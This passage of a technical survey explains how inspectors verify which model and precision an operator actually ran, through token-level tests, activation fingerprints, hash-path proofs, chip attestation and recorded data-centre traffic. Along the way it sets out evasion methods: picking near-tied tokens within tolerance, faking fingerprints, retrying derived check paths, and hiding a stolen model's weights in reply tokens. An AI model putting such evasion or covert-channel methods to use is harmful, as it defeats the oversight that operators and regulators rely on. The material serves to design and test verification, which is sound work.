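Many operators serve BF16 models and won't record every intermediate result. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, test such operators using only their replies. The inspector fixes the seed, which removes most of the randomness from a reply. Common serving software picks the token with the highest total of

score + T × noise

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is, and the noise is a random number for each token. An inspector who uses the same model and seed gets the same noise and nearly the same scores.

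Suppose the temperature is 1 and the inspector computes scores of 2.0 for "know" and 1.9 for "have", with noise of 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the inspector expects "have". If the operator returned "know", the gap between the totals is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it returned a token with a total of 0.9, the gap is 1.5, which is much harder to explain by rounding. Karvonen and colleagues average these gaps over many tokens and flag the operator if the average is too high. Between honest devices, over 98% of tokens match exactly and have a gap of zero.

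The test needs no extra data from the operator. The inspector also checks a reply faster than the operator generated it, because a model can process a finished reply all at once, often at three to five times the throughput of generating it.

The alternative is to compare the model's activations, the several thousand internal numbers it computes for each token. The operator multiplies a token's activations by a random matrix that the inspector also knows, which compresses them into a fingerprint of a few numbers. The inspector does the same and measures the distance between the two fingerprints, which is small when the activations are close.

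Karvonen and colleagues tried both methods on three open-weight models, with honest runs on A100 and H200 GPUs and different numbers of GPUs per model. They then changed one setting at a time. The table shows how well each method separated altered runs from honest ones on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest model to test. Scores range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, and they count only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches.

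| Change | Tokens only, 300 tokens | Tokens only, 3,000 tokens | Tokens only, 10,000 tokens | Fingerprints, 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.506 |
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored results for earlier tokens cut to 8 bits | 0.587 | 0.930 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.507 |

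The paper's abstract reports a value above 0.999 for 4-bit weights after 300 tokens, but that includes limits that flag many honest batches. The value is 0.977 for inspectors who need to keep false accusations rare. Even with a 1% false-positive rate, an inspector who checks 1,000 honest batches will wrongly flag about ten.

None of the altered runs used an entirely different model. A different model should produce larger gaps than a 4-bit copy of the right one and so take fewer tokens to detect, but the paper doesn't give a number.

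The fingerprints detect lower precision after a handful of tokens, but they don't check how the operator picked the tokens. An operator can write any reply, run the correct model on that text and send fingerprints that match. For example, a drone operator could report "return to base" when the model would have chosen to continue the search. The method still deters an operator who wants to save money, because producing the fingerprints requires running the full model. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both tests when the stakes are high.

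TOPLOC, an earlier method from 2025, also compares activations. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the operator records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer and encodes them as a polynomial to save space. Rounding shifts the values slightly, but if the model has been substituted, both the values and their positions should be different. TOPLOC applies the same limit to all models, and Karvonen and colleagues say this limit misses changes as small as a reduction in numerical precision.

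With a classifier trained for each model instead of the fixed limit, the same features identified 4-bit weights after a few tokens. With these classifiers, TOPLOC needed more data than the random fingerprints to reach the same accuracy. To detect the 8-bit stored results at a value of 0.999, with false alarms under 1%, TOPLOC needed 0.625 bytes per token on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.312 for the fingerprints. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the operator using an A100 and the inspector using an H200, it needed 32 bytes per token, compared with 7.25.

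### Deciding which differences are innocent

Statistical tests depend on which runs the inspector calls honest. Karvonen and colleagues ran the unaltered Qwen3-30B-A3B in both Hugging Face's software and vLLM, and expected both to count as honest. The Hugging Face runs had an average gap of 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 of the 4-bit version in vLLM. Counting them as honest would have loosened the limit enough to let many altered runs through. The researchers left the Hugging Face runs out of the main results and concluded that users have to decide which differences they accept.

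The same choice explains why the tokens-only test missed the change in temperature. Mixing honest runs from different GPUs widened the range of normal gaps until it covered the effect of the higher temperature. When the inspector used the same GPU type, number of GPUs and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. A test that tolerates more kinds of hardware is therefore less sensitive to small changes.

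A large gap doesn't show what caused it either. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, with the temperature at zero so that they didn't need a shared seed. The results from Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with the precision each company advertised. Those from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. Both could have been running the right weights at full precision and still failed a strict test. Conversely, a dishonest company could pass by running the full model only for requests at temperature zero, which it can recognize, and a cheaper one for everything else.

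### Opening a few paths through the run

The methods so far require the inspector to rerun the model, or at least part of it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, designed a protocol in which the inspector holds only a commitment to the weights and checks a few thousandths of a second's work. Each unit in a network computes its activation from the units that feed into it:

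aⱼ = φ(w₁ⱼa₁ + w₂ⱼa₂ + …)

where φ is a simple function such as ReLU. The operator records all the activations in a run and puts them in a hash tree, like the trees that operators use for weights. The inspector then follows a random path through the network:

1. The operator sends its answer and the root of the tree.
2. The inspector picks a random unit in the output layer.
3. The operator reveals that unit's activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights between them, with hashes to show that they match the two commitments.
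4. The inspector recomputes the activation and compares it with the revealed one.
5. The inspector picks one of the feeding units at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until the path reaches the input.

If a unit has ReLU, incoming activations of 2 and 1, and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, its activation must be 0.8. If the operator ran a model with different weights, its activations would not fit the committed weights. Anchuri and colleagues found that checking isolated random units works badly, because similar models differ little in their early layers. A path through the network always includes the late layers, where the differences are larger, and ends at an input that the operator can't change.

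The protocol takes milliseconds because the operator only hashes numbers it has already computed, rather than translating the run into equations modulo a prime and proving each step. For a run of Llama-2-7B on 64 tokens, Anchuri and colleagues committed to about 50 million activations in 5.8 milliseconds on a consumer GPU. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof. The inspector checked a path in 12.44 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. The proof was larger, however, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB.

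The guarantee is much weaker. Anchuri and colleagues' main result, which they call other-model soundness, covers an operator who runs a different model and commits honestly to that model's activations. They proved that this kind of cheating fails if models with different outputs also have different activations and a random path can detect the difference. They supported both conditions with experiments, one of which compared Llama-2-7B's chat version with its base model. The two models' weights differ by about 5%, and the committed activations differed from the recomputed ones by about 0.013 in the first block of layers and 0.267 in the last.

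An operator who tampers with the record can also run the right model, change one activation in a layer and compute everything after it correctly. Only the check on that one unit would fail. If the layer has 4,096 units, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through the altered unit. An inspector would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding it, enough to open much of the run. Anchuri and colleagues derive this 1/N limit for a layer of N units. They describe full protection for language models as an open problem and are working on ways to favour the units where tampering has the most effect.

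They argue that for a classifier with only two answers, the weaker guarantee extends to full protection, because a cheat can only flip the answer. This doesn't seem to fit the 1/N limit. Altering one unit in a wide layer could flip a two-way choice, such as whether a drone continues its search or returns, and a random path would almost always miss that unit.

The inspector also has to pick the path live. If the operator derived the path by hashing the commitment, as Sable's prover does, a dishonest operator could keep retrying until the path missed the altered unit. Each attempt takes milliseconds, so even a test that catches 99% of attempts would delay them by less than a second. Anchuri and colleagues leave a secure version without a live inspector to future work.

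Hardware variation is a further difficulty, because the published test accepts a path only if the recomputed activations equal the committed ones. An honest GPU and an inspector's processor would often differ in the last digits, so a practical version would need a tolerance. There appears to be room for one, since TAO's honest GPUs differed by around 0.00001 in FP32, a thousand times less than the smallest average gap between the two Llama models. The margin would be smaller in a 16-bit format, and smaller again if the operator substituted a lower-precision copy of the same model. Anchuri and colleagues warn that a cheat could exploit the rounding errors of low-precision models, and that case remains to be studied.

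### Changes that fit inside the tolerance

Like FlashProve's looser scoring rule, any tolerance lets a dishonest operator choose between nearly tied tokens. If an inspector allows a shift of 0.19, three times the typical shift that Cooper and colleagues measured between GPU types in BF16, the operator could change roughly 2% of tokens, based on the share of near-ties in their data. That is about ten tokens in a 500-token reply, whereas an honest device would differ from the reference at one or two by accident.

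Yao and colleagues tested this risk by attacking their own system. Their attacker knew the weights and thresholds, and added small errors to intermediate results, each within the limit, to make a chosen wrong answer overtake the right one. The success rates below are for the chosen answers that started closest to the top one, where the attack usually works best.

| Limit | Text classifier (BERT-large) | Image classifier (ResNet-152) | Qwen3-8B |
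|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |
| Bound that assumes random errors | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Thresholds measured on real GPUs | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The worst-case bound is the only limit that no honest device can exceed, so it gives the attacker the most freedom. Yao and colleagues conclude that inspectors need the measured thresholds, which held even when the researchers loosened them threefold.

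But the attacks on Qwen3-8B aimed at unlikely tokens. The reported numbers imply that the target tokens typically started about 18 points behind the top one, which makes the top token more than 50 million times as probable. The attack moved the lead by 0.77 on average within the measured thresholds, and by about 2 within the looser ones. Those shifts are too small to close a gap of 18, but in Cooper and colleagues' data the top token leads the runner-up by less than 0.77 roughly 8% of the time. An operator who only wanted to change the output where the top two tokens are nearly tied could probably do so often. Anchuri and colleagues' test of tampering with a language model's output has the same limitation, because it swapped the most probable token with the least probable. Swapping two nearly tied tokens would need far smaller changes.

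The result also raises a problem for TAO's dispute game. The deliberate changes built up to thousands of times the size of a typical honest difference, although Yao and colleagues found that honest errors don't grow from layer to layer and argue that permitted changes don't naturally build up. A challenger would notice the wrong final scores and start a dispute. But under the published rules, the search could end at a single operation whose output is within its threshold, and the committee would have to accept that output. The honest challenger might then lose its deposit.

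For near-ties, Yao and colleagues propose a tie-breaking rule agreed in advance, such as taking the first option in alphabetical order. Suppose the rule applies when the lead is below 0.10, and "return to base" leads "continue search". One drone computes a lead of 0.099, treats the options as tied and picks "continue search" because it comes first alphabetically. The other computes 0.101 and returns to base. The rule moves the disagreements from leads near zero to leads near 0.10, which are about as common, so honest devices would disagree about as often as before.

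They also reply that finding the right errors takes so many runs of the model that the attack costs an operator more than the operator earns from answering the request. This should hold for a company that sells replies, but a drone operator with something to hide may value one changed decision at far more than the price of a few hundred runs.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that a shared seed leaves an operator very little freedom, since even where honest devices disagree there are usually only two or three plausible tokens. But choosing among two or three tokens is enough to change what the system does if they stand for different actions. Averaging the gaps also hides single changes. In their data for Qwen3-30B-A3B on four A100s, honest runs had a gap above 2.58 about once in 10,000 tokens. One deliberate change with a gap of 2.5 adds 0.00025 to the average over 10,000 tokens, while chance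 moves that average by about 0.0006. Looking for large individual gaps would not catch it either, because an honest run of that length would contain one about as large. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens-only test, at the sizes they recommend, checks a batch as a whole, not each reply in it. They suggest running several tests side by side, including one that counts only the largest gaps, which reliably found a fault affecting 1% of tokens.

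An inspector who cares about individual decisions can use the lead, since a large enough lead guarantees the same choice in every run that passes the check. With a limit of 0.19, about 98% of the tokens in Cooper and colleagues' data would have a large enough lead. The operator could program both drones to take a safe default action, such as asking a human, whenever the lead is smaller. The lead would still sometimes be large enough on one drone but not on the other. One drone would then take the approved model's clear first choice while the other asked for help, which is easier to accept than two drones taking opposite actions.

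## Evidence from the hardware: attestation and recorded network traffic

Checks on outputs don't show which machine did the work, so a drone can fly with altered weights while a data centre supplies valid proofs. To catch this, an inspector needs evidence from the hardware. This can be attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it loaded, or a record of the network traffic entering and leaving a data centre.

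### How a chip attests to its software

Attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer puts into each chip. A remote party checks a machine in five steps:

1. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a running value inside the chip.
2. The remote party sends a new random number, so that the machine can't reuse an old statement.
3. The chip signs the running value and the random number with its secret key.
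4. The remote party uses the manufacturer's public records to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It then compares the running value with the one that the approved software should produce.
5. If the values match, the remote party sends its data, or the keys to decrypt data that the machine already holds.

Suppose a machine loads its firmware s₁, an operating system s₂ and a server program s₃. With H for the hash function, the running value changes like this:

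m₁ = H(0, s₁)

m₂ = H(m₁, s₂)

m₃ = H(m₂, s₃)

Changing any of the three programs changes m₃. Software can add to the running value but not overwrite it, so a malicious program can't remove its own hash after it starts. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat service that works this way. The server proves that it has a genuine AMD processor and a genuine NVIDIA H100 running in their protected modes. Hazy Research publishes the expected hash of the server's software, and the user's computer checks the server's hash against it.

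The weights normally load after the server program, so m₃ doesn't cover them. The attested program has to hash the weights itself and sign the result. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes such a scheme, which the company EQTY Lab is developing for training records. The hardware's keys sign the initial software and a temporary key, and the temporary key signs all the data and code that the machine loads later.

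### Anthropic's confidential inference design

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design that uses attestation to protect model weights and users' messages, which stay encrypted except where the software must process them. Most of the software on an inference server changes often, so the design treats it as untrusted. A small program called the loader runs on a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the server. Only the loader can decrypt data and pass it to the AI chip. It accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires several engineers to review the code.

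A security chip measures each stage of startup on the loader's machine. A key server checks these measurements and releases the decryption keys only if the loader is the reviewed version and its debugging features are off.

This design protects secrets, but an inspector comparing devices would need more. The loader accepts any signed program, so attesting to the loader alone doesn't show which program or weights produced a given reply. The loader would also have to sign a record of both. Whoever runs the key server decides which software counts as trusted, and Anthropic says it is exploring versions in which outside parties validate the code and run their own key servers. The design still relies on Anthropic's computing providers for physical security, because the features for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established.

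Anthropic called the work an early sketch in June 2025. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper about another confidential system for serving language models, still described the work as a high-level design.

### What is on sale, and what it costs

GPU attestation is already commercially available. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode that encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU and lets the GPU sign an attestation report. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that only Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud offered H100s in this mode for production use, and that no cloud provider yet offered the newer B100 in it. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites Google's documentation for confidential machines that pair the H100 with Intel processors. Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026) reported that NVIDIA's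 next platform, Vera Rubin, was entering volume production, with confidential computing for a whole rack of GPUs.

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that a B300 in confidential mode multiplied BF16 matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. Most of the delay in serving a model on one GPU comes from the encrypted traffic between the GPU and the main processor. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that sending one command to a B200 took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 normally. A test program that sent about 181 commands at each step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. When it bundled the commands into one, it took 1.04 times as long.

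The total slowdown therefore depends on the software. Asad and Grunseid measured 1% to 3% for well-configured inference, 30% to 40% for standard software in unfavourable settings, and 10% to 13% for training on eight GPUs. Yin and Wang measured a loss of 13% to 27% when serving models on the B300, and changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in one test. All four researchers work for companies that sell confidential computing, and most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. Even a 40% slowdown is small compared with the time Sable needs to prove a run.

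### What attestation adds to a proof, and what it leaves out

Attestation ties a claim to a physical machine. Suppose the attested software on a drone signs every input and action with a key that never leaves the chip. The operator then can't fill the flight log with answers from a data centre, because those answers would lack the drone's signature. Unlike proving, signing takes so little computation that the drone can do it for every decision. But a signature, like a proof, doesn't show that the camera image was genuine. NVIDIA also designed the GPUs above for servers, so a small drone would need a different chip with similar features.

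Even so, two machines that attest to the same code and weights may produce different outputs, because the same software can run different kernels on different types of GPU. Attestation would also fail to detect faults in approved software, such as the compiler error at Anthropic.

Attestation can support a claim of equivalence if the operators also use deterministic kernels. If both machines then attest to the same weights and the same version of everything that affects rounding, they must give the same output for the same input and random seed. In EigenAI's service, for example, attestation could confirm that an operator used the required GPU type and software. This argument depends on the attestation being sound, so the inspector has to trust the chip maker rather than a mathematical proof.

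### Trust in the chip maker

Whoever controls the manufacturer's signing keys can make a false statement look genuine. Researchers have occasionally found serious flaws in such protections. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that NVIDIA did not claim its confidential mode could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, which include the B100, B200 and B300, encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that they do, while Yin and Wang say that the chip blocks access to the memory without encrypting it. The difference matters if the operator can open the machine and try to read the memory directly.

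Attestation leaves a further gap for large models, which need several GPUs. On a shared B300 server, the data centre's software sets up the links between the GPUs. Yin and Wang found that a customer can check each GPU's attestation report but cannot verify this software or the tables that route traffic between the GPUs.

Petrie and Aarne think that attested software may be enough for a regulator within one country, where a company could hardly hide a major effort to defeat it. They doubt that it would stop a sophisticated actor with unrestricted physical access, which a drone's operator has.

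### Recording traffic when the two sides share no trusted chip

Rival states have the least reason to trust each other's chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that they won't trust commercial vendors to hold out against foreign governments, let alone their own. The proposed alternative is to watch the cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed the recording device, and the working paper builds a complete inspection around such devices:

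1. Guards and inspectors make sure that all data enters and leaves the data centre through monitored optical fibres.
2. A device on each fibre hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A passive glass splitter gives the operator a copy, so the operator can check that nothing else gets out.
3. The operator stores the traffic itself, or keeps the means to reproduce it, with a list of what it contained.
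4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator delivers the matching traffic to a sealed room inside the data centre.
5. Three sets of computers, trusted respectively by the operator, the verifier and a third party, check the traffic against the hashes and rerun the model.
6. If all three agree, a short result leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

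The trusted computers can be small and simple because they can hand the heavy arithmetic to an untrusted GPU. They give it the inputs but not the claimed output, so a compromised GPU can't just return the answer the operator wants.

The hashes fix the record when the traffic passes, so the operator can't replace an answer afterwards. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the data centre handled a million requests or a billion. With a billion requests, though, that 0.1% is a million false records. Cankaya argues that random checks still deter a state that wants to cheat in secret, because the first failed check would expose it.

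### Why recorded traffic requires reproducible outputs

Rerunning the sampled requests brings back the problem of rounding, because the three sets of computers deliberately use different hardware. Their outputs could differ even for an honest run, and then no result would leave the room. If the verifier accepts small differences instead, the operator can hide a message in ordinary replies by choosing between nearly tied tokens.

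Cankaya and colleagues estimate that such choices could carry about 0.1 bits per token, even when the verifier reruns the model with the same random seed. For a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that amounts to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

A stolen one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so it could leave in 200,000 seconds, a little over two days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is fully busy and the operator controls every reply. The leak rate is still far higher than the paper's estimates for the other hidden channels that would remain.

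Cankaya proposes that the operator keep its fast kernels and log everything that affects rounding: the GPU type, the weights, the software versions, how the GPUs share the model, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes while the model answers requests, so the running log can be as short as one whole number per step. The trusted computers can then imitate the original rounding in software, as Hawkeye does for single matrix multiplications. Cankaya reports doing this for Qwen3 4B, a complete language model, but the program is not yet optimized for speed, which limits how many samples the verifier can check.

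Some mismatches will still come from faulty memory or software errors. Cankaya warns that a cheating party could blame every failed check on a malfunction, and that the agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every malfunction as cheating. The two sides therefore have to test the system for false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

### Guarantee processors

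A guarantee processor is a small additional processor that would monitor an AI chip and sign a certificate that the chip had followed agreed rules. Attestation records what a machine loaded, but a guarantee processor could also check what the machine computed, without sending the weights anywhere. Petrie and Aarne propose sealing the guarantee processor in an enclosure that shows signs of tampering or permanently disables the AI chip when opened.

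The guarantee processor needs to recheck only part of the AI chip's work. NVIDIA's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so rechecking one unit's work would take roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power. To compare two devices, each device's guarantee processor could recheck random pieces of the computation against the committed weights. Both AI chips would still have to follow the same rounding rules, or each processor could approve a different answer.

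Building the processor into the AI chip would give the best security, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to fall out of use in frontier AI. A replacement for the network card would be quicker and could work with existing chips, but an attacker could detach it more easily. They suggest earning trust by publishing the design and scanning randomly chosen chips, or by fitting three processors from different manufacturers and taking a vote among their outputs.

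Cankaya recommends that researchers give low priority to developing general-purpose processors and AI chips that two rival states could both trust. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear inspections and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Petrie and Aarne are counting on a small, open design being easier to audit than a GPU, though their design would still be far more complex than the inspection chips. Inspectors of data centres can avoid the need for a mutually trusted processor by recording network traffic. But a drone in flight has no fibre to tap and no guards around it, so its inspector has to trust some chip on board.

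Most of the hardware for these schemes doesn't exist yet:

| Mechanism | What exists | What is still a design | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU attestation | Commercial products | Attestation of the links between GPUs in a shared B300 server | Yin and Wang |
| Device that hashes a data centre's traffic | Ordinary network taps, and a software simulation at about 39 million bits per second, while a typical fibre carries 100 billion | The device itself, which a small team might demonstrate within months | Cankaya and colleagues |
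| Sealed room for rerunning samples | A program that imitates GPU rounding for one small language model | The room and its cross-checked computers | Cankaya |
| Guarantee processor | A prototype that measures a chip's power use | A processor that checks the computation, and its enclosure | Petrie and Aarne |
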